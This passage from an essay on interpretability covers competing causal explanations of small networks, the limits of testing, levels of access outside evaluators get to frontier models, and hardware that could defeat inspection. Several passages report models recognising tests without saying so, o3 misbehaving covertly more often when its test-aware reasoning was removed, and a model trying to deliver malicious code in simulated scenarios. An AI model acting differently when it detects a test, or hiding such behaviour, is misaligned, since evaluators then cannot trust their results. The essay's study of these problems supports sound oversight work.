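On inputs of 0 and 1, the network seems to count the inputs that are on (a₁) and subtract 2 if both are, which is the only case where a₂ is 1. But we can also write the output as

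y = (a₁ − a₂) − a₂

The difference a₁ − a₂ is 1 when at least one input is on, and 0 otherwise. On this reading, the network computes whether at least one input is on and subtracts 1 if both are.

Turning off the "both on" signal and leaving everything else alone does not decide between the two explanations, because they disagree about what else has to stay fixed. With both inputs on, a₁ is 2 and a₂ is 1. Under the counting explanation, we keep a₁ at 2 and set a₂ to 0. The output is 2, as that explanation predicts. Under the "at least one" explanation, we keep a₁ − a₂ at 1, so a₁ has to fall to 1 when a₂ falls to 0. The output is then 1, also as predicted.

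Both explanations pass every test of this kind. Their supporters agree about every weight, activation and experimental result. They disagree only about which experiment changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, and the network's file doesn't contain the answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm and a network can agree exactly under matching interventions without revealing where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

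In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested how common it is for a network to have more than one valid explanation by listing all the candidate explanations of very small networks that compute logical functions. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of the activations equally well. The networks were small enough to search completely, so the ambiguity could not be due to overlooked evidence.

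### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

Larger networks give researchers even more freedom. To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, they look for a mapping that converts the network's activations into new numbers, some of which should correspond to a variable in the algorithm. They then replace those numbers with the ones from a run on another input, convert the full set back into activations, and make the same swap in the algorithm. The score is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

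Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping between an algorithm and a network's activations can be as complicated as we like, practically any algorithm gets a perfect score on any network that does the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. Both are approximately true of language models. The activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough mapping can in effect compute the algorithm's answer itself and choose activations that lead to it, which gives the algorithm a perfect score even if the network doesn't implement it.

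Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can also be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on choosing which of two names completes a sentence, a task only the larger models had learned. The algorithm they tried to map onto the models checks the order in which the names appear. With a complicated mapping, it scored 100% even on untrained models with random weights. These models can't be following an algorithm for a task they never learned, so when the mapping is this flexible, a perfect score is very weak evidence that a model follows the algorithm.

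### Restricting the mappings

A natural reply is to allow only simple mappings. Many researchers use rotations, which describe the same activations along a new set of perpendicular directions. In the Pythia experiment, rotations approached a perfect score only when the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task. Geiger and colleagues also give an example in which a rotation was useful. A network had learned to determine whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, such as when the objects in each pair match. Psychologists had suggested an algorithm that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. Researchers could not find the algorithm's steps in separate groups of neurons, but found them after a rotation.

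Allowing only rotations would also rule out the "at least one" explanation of the exclusive-or network, because its two variables don't correspond to perpendicular directions. But this only settles the question if we have reason to believe that networks store their variables in perpendicular directions. Sutter and colleagues found the results for simple mappings intuitively convincing, but had no formal argument for preferring them. Some small networks store information in ways that no linear mapping can separate, so allowing only linear mappings could also miss a correct explanation.

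Simple mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. People who add 27 and 64 carry a 1 from the units to the tens, and an obvious guess is that the model has a signal for this. If so, replacing that signal with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a signal, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found one that controlled the answer well.

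The model doesn't seem to use the connection that the mapping found between carrying and the answer. One direction in the activations distinguishes sums that carry from sums that don't, and a separate direction changes the answer by 10. The mapping combines the two, so a swap turns a difference along the first direction into a change along the second. Removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do. Other parts of the model could have compensated for the removal, so the small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive, but together the results are good evidence that the mapping created the connection.

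This resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the direction that changes the output can be one the model normally uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that suitable linear mappings exist under fairly ordinary conditions, and that even rotations can have this problem under stricter conditions. In a deliberately absurd test, they found a mapping that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B preferred a singular or plural verb. Researchers who report a high score on swaps should therefore also report a removal test and a comparison with an algorithm that the model can't be using.

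### Judging explanations by what they predict

Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. An explanation fitted to one set of inputs should also work on others. Testing explanations on new inputs exposes some of the worst cases. For example, a complicated mapping that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names scored low on sentences with different names.

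However, the perfect scores on untrained models also came from sentences that the researchers had kept out of the mapping's training, but the names in those sentences had appeared in training. Testing on new examples is not enough if they resemble the old ones too closely, and it isn't always obvious in advance which differences will matter.

If we only want predictions, several explanations may not be a problem. An engineer who needs to know the exclusive-or network's output can use either formula. But people often want to know what a network represents, for example whether a model that behaved well in a test had recognised it was being tested. Two explanations could predict the same behaviour but answer that question differently. In that case, I would trust a claim about what the model recognised only if several methods with different assumptions supported it.

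A simple explanation can also be more useful than one that fits better. Suppose the network that compares pairs of objects gives a wrong answer for one particular pair. An algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, but we would then have to treat the wrong answer as the network's normal behavior. The simple algorithm doesn't match the network on that pair, so we can use it to say that the network mistook two different objects for the same. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can only describe a network as getting something wrong if we sometimes prefer a simpler explanation to a more accurate one.

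### Inputs that nobody has run

People can't avoid these problems by testing a model on every possible text, even if they care only about what it does and not how. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Goodfire's ten servers could process about 14,000 of these a second, ten times the earlier rate of 1,400 because the texts are a tenth as long, and running them all would take about 2 × 10³⁵ years. With the same vocabulary, the number of possible texts of Kimi K3's maximum length has about 4.9 million digits.

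Testing a sample gives weaker assurance. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, we can be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 inputs in a million. A service with 100 million requests a day could still have up to 300 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it does not apply when someone searches for the rare input that makes the model fail, or when the model behaves differently because it detects a test.

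White-box access also lets us reason from the weights. The exclusive-or network accepts any two numbers, so nobody could test all its inputs, but we can prove that its output never exceeds 1. Let s be the sum of the inputs. Three cases cover every possible value of s. If s is 0 or less, both neurons are at zero and so is the output. If s is between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active and the output is s. If s is more than 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is less than 1.

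Proving that a network never behaves a certain way is difficult because the number of cases can double with each added neuron. If each neuron is either active or inactive, 1,000 neurons could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Proofs can often skip most of them, but a proof also needs a precise statement of what the model must never do. "The output never exceeds 1" is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to define "never helps with a cyberattack" in terms of tokens. In theory, a network can also have hidden behaviours that no efficient inspection can detect, even with access to every weight.

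## Who can reach the weights and the machines to run them

Very few people can fully inspect the most capable models, and even full inspection leaves some questions open. Outsiders don't have permission to examine the weights of the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and most lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.

### What each grade of access allows

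A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let outsiders use it through an interface, a program that accepts certain requests and returns certain results. The table shows which of the four powers of full inspection each level of access provides.

| Grade of access | Read weights | Record activations | Change weights or activations | Repeat a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | No | No | Roughly, with new random draws |
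| Output probabilities | No | Only the final result | No | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | No | No | Weights, but without choosing which | Roughly |
| Activations and gradients through an interface | Not directly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weights themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and checkpoints | No | No | No | No |

Access to output probabilities saves a lot of testing. If a model answers a question with "yes" once in 1,000 runs, a tester who sees only text needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With access to the probabilities, the tester can read the 0.1% directly after a single forward pass.

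Evaluators look for hidden abilities in a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. If a model refuses to explain a cyberattack but explains it well after training on a few examples, its earlier safety training probably hid the knowledge without removing it.

Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an interface that lets people run any procedure on a model without copying its weights. They list 15 things an auditor might do. Black-box access allows four of them, including standard tests and attacks written by hand, and output probabilities add a fifth. De facto white-box access allows ten in total, and having the weights adds only the ability to copy them. The remaining four require "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as its source code and training data.

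These labels don't have fixed meanings. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data and viewing activations as grey-box access, while Casper's list allows fine-tuning only from de facto white-box access upward. A company that offers "grey-box access" could mean a few probabilities or a recording of every neuron. Even an evaluator who receives a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, may be able only to send it text, which Charnock's team lists as a form of black-box access.

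### The models that researchers study

Researchers don't need anyone's permission to study open-weight models, but they have mostly studied weak ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 interpretability papers from an earlier review and noted the largest open-weight model in each. They compared these models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%. The best open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, scored above 85%. When a model had no published score, the team estimated one from similar models.

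A model that barely beats guessing can't do most of the things people want to explain. Researchers kept using such models after better ones became available, and Fiotto-Kaufman's team suspected that engineering and computing costs were part of the reason.

That count is from 2024 and would probably look better today, but mainly because small models have improved. Llama-3.1-8B gets about two thirds of the MMLU questions right and fits on one processor, and many studies from 2026 use it. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters. Work on models of that size, like Goodfire's recording of Kimi K2 Thinking, is still unusual.

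### Sending an experiment to a shared model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open-weight models running for researchers to share. They write their experiments with NNsight, the software from the "truth" and "lie" example, and add one setting to the code to send an experiment to NDIF.

NNsight records the researcher's instructions as a graph before carrying them out. The graph is a list of operations with links showing which operation uses which result. Two kinds of link connect the graph to the model. A getter copies a value out of the model's calculation, and a setter writes one in. In the "truth" and "lie" experiment, a setter writes 10 into three neurons in layer 16, and a getter copies the final output.

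The links can't form a loop. For example, a researcher can't use a reading from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10. But they can do activation patching, which could mean copying layer 10's activations from a run on one text into a run on another.

NNsight sends the finished graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded. If the model is split across several processors, each receives the whole graph but handles only its own share of the weights. The server runs the model with the researcher's operations added and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

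Doing calculations on the server can save a lot of time. Recording one site in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model for 1,500 tokens produces 1.97 GB of data. At 60 MB a second, the network speed in one of the team's tests, downloading it would take 33 seconds. A researcher who only wants to know how far a patch shifted the model from "Rome" to "Paris" can have the server calculate the shift and send back one number. Petals, an earlier service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send activations to the user for editing and receive them back. It was about as fast as NDIF at ordinary text prediction but much slower at patching.

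Several people can use the same copy of a model at once because each graph contains only known operations and affects only its own request. Garçon, a system that Anthropic built for its own staff, lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate copy. Sharing also avoids the wait for a model to load, which is longer for larger models. In Fiotto-Kaufman's tests, remote experiments were faster than local ones for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

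NDIF provides the hardware researchers need, but it hosts only models whose weights are already public. Fiotto-Kaufman's team argues that companies could run the same kind of service for private models without releasing the weights, and encourages them to do so.

### The European pilot

*eDIF* describes an attempt to build a similar service in Europe, at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The pilot ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The organisers chose 16 researchers from seven countries out of 29 applicants. The participants rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, and by late June their requests had peaked at more than 700 in a day. They were specialists who wanted such a service, so other researchers might rate it differently.

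The server had eight processors with 48 GB of memory each, or 384 GB in total. The software couldn't put two models on the same processor, so GPT-2 Small took up a whole one, though its weights need only about 0.25 GB at 2 bytes per weight. A model with 8 billion parameters took two processors, and one with 70 billion took the other five. The three models' weights would fill only about 41% of the memory. The models also need working memory, but the organisers still found that much of the capacity went unused.

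Models spread over several processors sometimes crashed. The team also tried university supercomputers, but these give each user a fixed time slot, and a shared service has to keep its models loaded. Kimi K3's weights would need about four times the memory of the Ansbach server. A service of this size can therefore help academics move from small to medium-sized models, but it can't give them the largest open-weight models.

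### How well open-weight models stand in for closed ones

The best open-weight models are close behind the closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He based this on benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The gap varies by subject, and Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

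The lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models hardly matters for general questions, such as whether each neuron has a single function or when ablation gives misleading results. Open-weight models are also useful for studying behaviour that comes with greater ability. If models get better at recognising tests as they become more capable, for example, researchers should be able to look for the activity behind this in an open-weight model soon after the behaviour appears in a closed one.

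But studying an open-weight model can't establish whether a particular closed model is safe, because models with similar abilities can behave very differently. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 often tried to deliver malicious code and Claude Mythos 5.1 almost never did. If two models from the same developer can differ that much, a Chinese model with similar benchmark scores is a poor guide to either. And no one could have found the faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies by studying Kimi.

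Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released. Downloading a model's weights gives a researcher all four powers over the finished network, but usually no training data or checkpoints. A few smaller model families, such as Pythia and OLMo, include both.

### Outside evaluators before autumn 2026

Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to assess a specific closed model. In January 2024 Casper and colleagues reported that, as far as was publicly known, outside audits of the leading private models had all relied on black-box access and some documentation. They also noted that companies had lobbied to limit access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper's team calls that claim unsubstantiated.

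Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found that access had improved somewhat. A few evaluators could now read a model's raw reasoning and had more time. But two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and UK AISI, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* described grey-box and white-box access as "highly limited", though it cited the British and American government institutes as examples of deeper access.

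METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Outsiders usually see only models that are about to be released, so this was a big step. But raw reasoning is still text, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

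Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outsiders now need access to more than a model's text, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, methods that read activations detected this unwritten recognition in 6.5% of cases. The model wrote that it might be in a test in only 0.8% of cases, so an auditor who saw only text would have missed most of the recognition.

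The post also describes an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on the model o3. When researchers deleted the parts of the model's reasoning that mentioned a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding reasoning that mentioned a test lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Outsiders couldn't have run this experiment without OpenAI's help, because an ordinary interface doesn't let users edit a model's reasoning partway through and have the model continue from there.

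Apollo wants evaluators to have access to activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect that a model recognises tests. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as a company's own, unless the company can show that they don't need it. If Anthropic suppresses a model's recognition of tests in its own safety checks, for instance, outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access, but the argument for equal access is strong because without it, outsiders can't check the results that depend on a company's white-box experiments.

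### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo had called for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), partly because a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release, and tests of the finished version come too late to prevent that.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment and internal tools. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. The table shows what is known about each arrangement. For three of the OpenAI pilots, it uses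 the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can examine | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like" access, including internal tools | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Outputs of checkpoints from one large training run, transcripts, monitoring records | Not in the quoted terms |
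| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts | Not in the published terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Yes |

"Employee-like access" leaves unclear whether METR can read activations at Anthropic, because employees have different permissions. Only some employees, such as interpretability researchers, need to record activations. OpenAI promises Apollo the tools and computing power for independent testing, but these may or may not support white-box methods.

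Goodfire is the only organisation in OpenAI's programme whose stated task is to analyse model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's access shows that OpenAI can open its models' internals to outsiders, but the public can't rely on the arrangement as an independent audit.

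The other pilots mainly extend outside-the-box access. Evaluators can see training records, unreleased models and the company's own tests, which may be more useful than activations for some questions. For example, an auditor can learn from the records that a company's monitoring software doesn't cover all its agents, without inspecting the inside of any model.

The terms also limit what evaluators can tell the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. OpenAI can ask for redactions and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.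 Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers know that METR saw the evidence and roughly what kind it was, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

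OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and covering training, testing and internal use. By early December Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing publicly. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the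 limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. The agreement lets Apollo explain publicly how its access was limited, so its reports should make clear how much it was able to examine.

### What the White House accord and EU rules require

The companies' promises come partly from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026. Anthropic says these include a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

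A promise to hire an auditor doesn't determine what the auditor can inspect. As Anthropic describes the pledge, a company could keep it by hiring someone who sees only text and documents. OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. However, Goodfire is the only participant with a clear mandate to look inside the models.

The European Union has more detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply. Apollo points out that the code mentions activations, gradients and logits when it describes adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators, though only "as appropriate". For outside evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues, the code requires "appropriate" access without saying what that means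 in practice. It allows companies to follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock's team proposes a level of access for each:

| Standard in the code | Model access | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| State of the art | Grey-box | Substantial | Large gains in ability |
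| More innovative | White-box | Comprehensive | Major leaps in ability, or when a release depends on the result |

The proposal isn't binding, and a company could follow it without giving outsiders white-box access. Apollo, writing four months later, wants governments to make access to activations part of the state of the art for evaluating whether people could lose control of a model. The two positions are closer than they appear, because Charnock's team expects the standards to change and its table of access methods already allows grey-box evaluators to view some activations. They mainly disagree about whether outsiders also need to change activations.

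The code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is about four times as long as the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. More time lets evaluators design tests for a particular model and repeat those that fail, but it can delay a release. The developer may also change the model in the meantime, so the evaluators' results might not apply to the final version.

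### Why developers refuse and what could be done

Developers' most obvious worry is theft, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for its training or accepting its safeguards. An interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since activations and gradients carry information about the weights. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the gradient of the output with respect to the second neuron's activation is −2, which is that neuron's outgoing weight. Someone who collected enough of these values could reconstruct the whole network.

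Copying a large model's weights through its answers would take an enormous number of answers, so a developer can protect the weights by limiting how much data leaves the server. Suppose a private model is the size of Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, and its evaluators can take out 1 GB a day. Even if every byte they took out revealed a new byte of the weights, copying them all would take more than four years.

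Such a limit doesn't protect trade secrets, which may fit into a few bytes. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers inferred details of a model's design from its output probabilities alone. Suppose a model has a stream two numbers wide and a vocabulary of three tokens, and its final weights turn the stream (a, b) into the scores a, b and a + b. The third score is then always the sum of the first two, whatever the text. An outsider who notices this can conclude that the three scores are computed from only two numbers. Similar patterns in the scores of a large model can reveal the width of its stream.

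Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Companies can ask them to sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods for evaluators. Redactions protect secrets too, but they can remove the evidence readers need to judge a conclusion for themselves, as METR's report on Anthropic shows.

Giving evaluators access also creates a risk of misuse. They often need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and that version could help someone plan a cyberattack. They may also discover ways around the safeguards that would be dangerous if leaked. Charnock's team suggests giving evaluators temporary accounts with only the permissions they need and logging everything they do. Casper and colleagues suggest a secure room for the most sensitive work. These measures take staff time, another drawback that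 companies mention, but banks and drug companies already accept similar arrangements for their inspectors.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a three-part technical solution. Special hardware protects the model's data while the processor is using it, a standard interface gives evaluators the measurements they need without the raw weights, and a controlled exit limits what they can take away. Charnock's team cautions that such privacy tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate.

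OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire is a counterexample to the same proposal's premise that developers won't give outsiders access to a model's internal computations because of the risk to trade secrets. Goodfire's staff can see much of what a white-box auditor would need, and OpenAI evidently considers the risk acceptable when the findings help its own researchers. Better security would make independent white-box audits easier to arrange, but companies may still hesitate to give that access to people who could publish unfavourable results.

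## What a system must be like for full inspection to remain possible

Researchers with permission and enough processors can inspect today's networks because a trained network is a digital file that stays the same while the model runs, and because a digital computer can repeat a calculation exactly. Engineers could build future systems without these properties, and some current systems lack one or two of them.

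### Weights that work on any machine

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton described neural networks whose learned values would work only in one physical device. He called this mortal computation, explaining that such a computation "dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

This could happen with analog chips. An analog chip can store a weight as the conductance of a tiny component (how easily current flows through it) and represent the activation as a voltage. The current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the component does the multiplication, and the currents add up where the wires meet. This saves energy, mainly because the chip doesn't have to move weights between memory and processor, but no two components are exactly alike.

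Suppose engineers train the exclusive-or network on such a chip. The second neuron's outgoing weight should be −2, but its component passes 25% more current than its setting implies, so training sets it to −1.6 (−1.6 × 1.25 = −2). On another chip, the corresponding component passes 25% less current than its setting implies. If someone copies the −1.6 setting to that chip, the effective weight is −1.6 × 0.75 = −1.2, and when both inputs are 1, the output is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 instead of 0.

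One such error would be easy to measure and correct, but with billions of components, researchers might be unable to give colleagues a working copy or to replace the network when the chip fails. They could not repeat a run on another machine, and reading a weight would require a physical measurement with its own error. Gradients would also be less reliable because, as *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) points out, the backward sweep needs perfect knowledge of the forward pass. Hinton's proposed training method avoids the backward sweep by having each layer learn from two forward passes, one on real data that should raise its activity and one on false data that should lower it.

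Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea of mortal computation. It may be an ordinary computation that the programmer doesn't fully know, in which case better measurements could make it inspectable. Or it may depend on physical properties that no standard set of instructions captures, in which case even a perfect list of settings would leave out part of what the network does.

Analog hardware has become much denser, but it still has these problems. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a research chip with 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 1,700 square millimetres, roughly the area of two large GPU chips, and Kimi K3 would need 0.58 square metres. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) explains that conductances vary between devices and drift over time, which alters the effective weights. *VeRA+* (2026) uses two small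 sets of digital scaling factors to compensate for drift in one kind of analog memory.

Language models are especially sensitive to such errors. According to *Beyond Autoregression*, if hardware noise changes one token, that token stays in the text and can distort every later prediction. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) adds that noise also affects the stored keys and values that attention uses, an effect earlier work had largely overlooked.

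Most of this work is about running already-trained networks, so a digital master file can still exist. Researchers can inspect that file as usual, but it describes what the chip should compute, and they can only find out how far the chip departs from it by taking measurements.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely, for example with neurons that communicate in spikes. Some, such as Intel's Loihi 2, are digital, and their weights can be copied exactly. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a network on an analog chip can learn to work around the chip's flaws, but that this ties the network to that chip. *Mortal Computation* (2023), by Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston, argues that AI with human-like general intelligence may require mortal computation, in which the software can't be separated from its hardware. If so, the most capable systems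 would also be among the hardest to inspect.

Current frontier models meet this condition. Willison quotes Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in 2026 that the company trains and serves Claude on four families of chips. Each family needs its own software, but the weights can move between them.

### Weights that stay fixed during the experiment

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights and then release it. A system with continual learning would keep adjusting its weights while people used it, which would make experiments harder to interpret.

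Suppose the exclusive-or network learns from each run, and the first run raises the first neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 1.1. A researcher runs the network with both inputs at 1 and gets 0, then holds the second neuron at zero, runs the network again with the same inputs, and gets 2.2. The ablation accounts for 2 of this, and the weight change accounts for the other 0.2.

The researcher can still read weights and record activations, but can no longer repeat a run. In a digital system, the researcher can easily fix this by saving the weights before the first run and reloading them before the second.

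To study how such a system changes over months, researchers could save many copies of the weights, or save only the first copy and every later input, and then replay the learning. Replaying takes far less storage, but every step has to repeat exactly, because a small difference in one update affects all the later ones. Explanations would also go out of date. A neuron that detects car parts in March might do something else by June, and a safety test would apply only to the version that evaluators tested. If every user's copy learned separately, there could be millions of versions.

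Continual learning would be a much greater obstacle on an analog chip, where researchers can't reload an exact earlier state. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) presents mortal computation as a possible next step for systems that learn while they run, but acknowledges that people could no longer copy such a program to millions of machines. The algorithms are still far from frontier scale. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm*, for example, tested Hinton's method on handwritten digits and film reviews.

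As far as is publicly known, the weights of frontier models stay fixed while people use them. In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that "the model file never changes and is immutable once loaded", as Willison records. That statement is old, but Anthropic still releases improvements as separate models, such as Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

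### Runs that give the same result twice

Even with fixed weights, two runs on the same text can differ slightly, because rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions. Splitting a sum into two halves can be enough to change it. Take the four numbers 0.1, 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 0.1, whose true sum is 0.2. After rounding, 0.1 + 10²⁰ is still 10²⁰, so adding the numbers from left to right gives

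((0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰) + 0.1 = 0 + 0.1 = 0.1

while adding each half first gives

(0.1 + 10²⁰) + (−10²⁰ + 0.1) = 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0

The sum comes to 0.2 only if the two large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) includes a less extreme example, in which adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, then tested how much this matters in a language model. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. The temperature was set to zero, so the software always picked the most probable token. The model still wrote 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York"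 and 8 in "New York City".

Thinking Machines found that a typical forward pass adds its numbers in an order that depends on how many requests the server processes together, not on which core finishes first. Many people had blamed such differences on the GPU's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time. The software may split one long sum into parts, like the two halves above, to keep several cores busy when there are few requests, while each core can do a whole sum by itself when there are many. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

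The company fixed this by rewriting the three operations that add up many numbers (matrix multiplication, attention and the rescaling step) so that they add in the same order however many requests there are. In attention, for example, the old version might split 1,000 stored tokens into four groups of 250 on one occasion and into a different number of groups on another. The new version always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 in the last one. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

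Later work suggests that this slowdown is avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical results from ordinary software by fixing the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was split across processors and the number of requests processed together. Two physical cards of the same type, rented from different companies, produced identical results down to the last bit, which analog chips can't do. The only true randomness came from a few programs for models with integer weights, in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. The same model gave repeatable results with a different program.

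An experimenter who ignores these details could mistake a rounding difference for an effect of the experiment. If a model's answer changes at the 103rd token when a researcher steers it, the researcher should check whether the answer also changes between two ordinary runs before crediting the steering. This check is especially important for models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a tiny difference early on can lead such models to a completely different line of reasoning. Researchers can avoid this by having the model read the same finished text in both runs, so that a rounding difference can't change which tokens come next.

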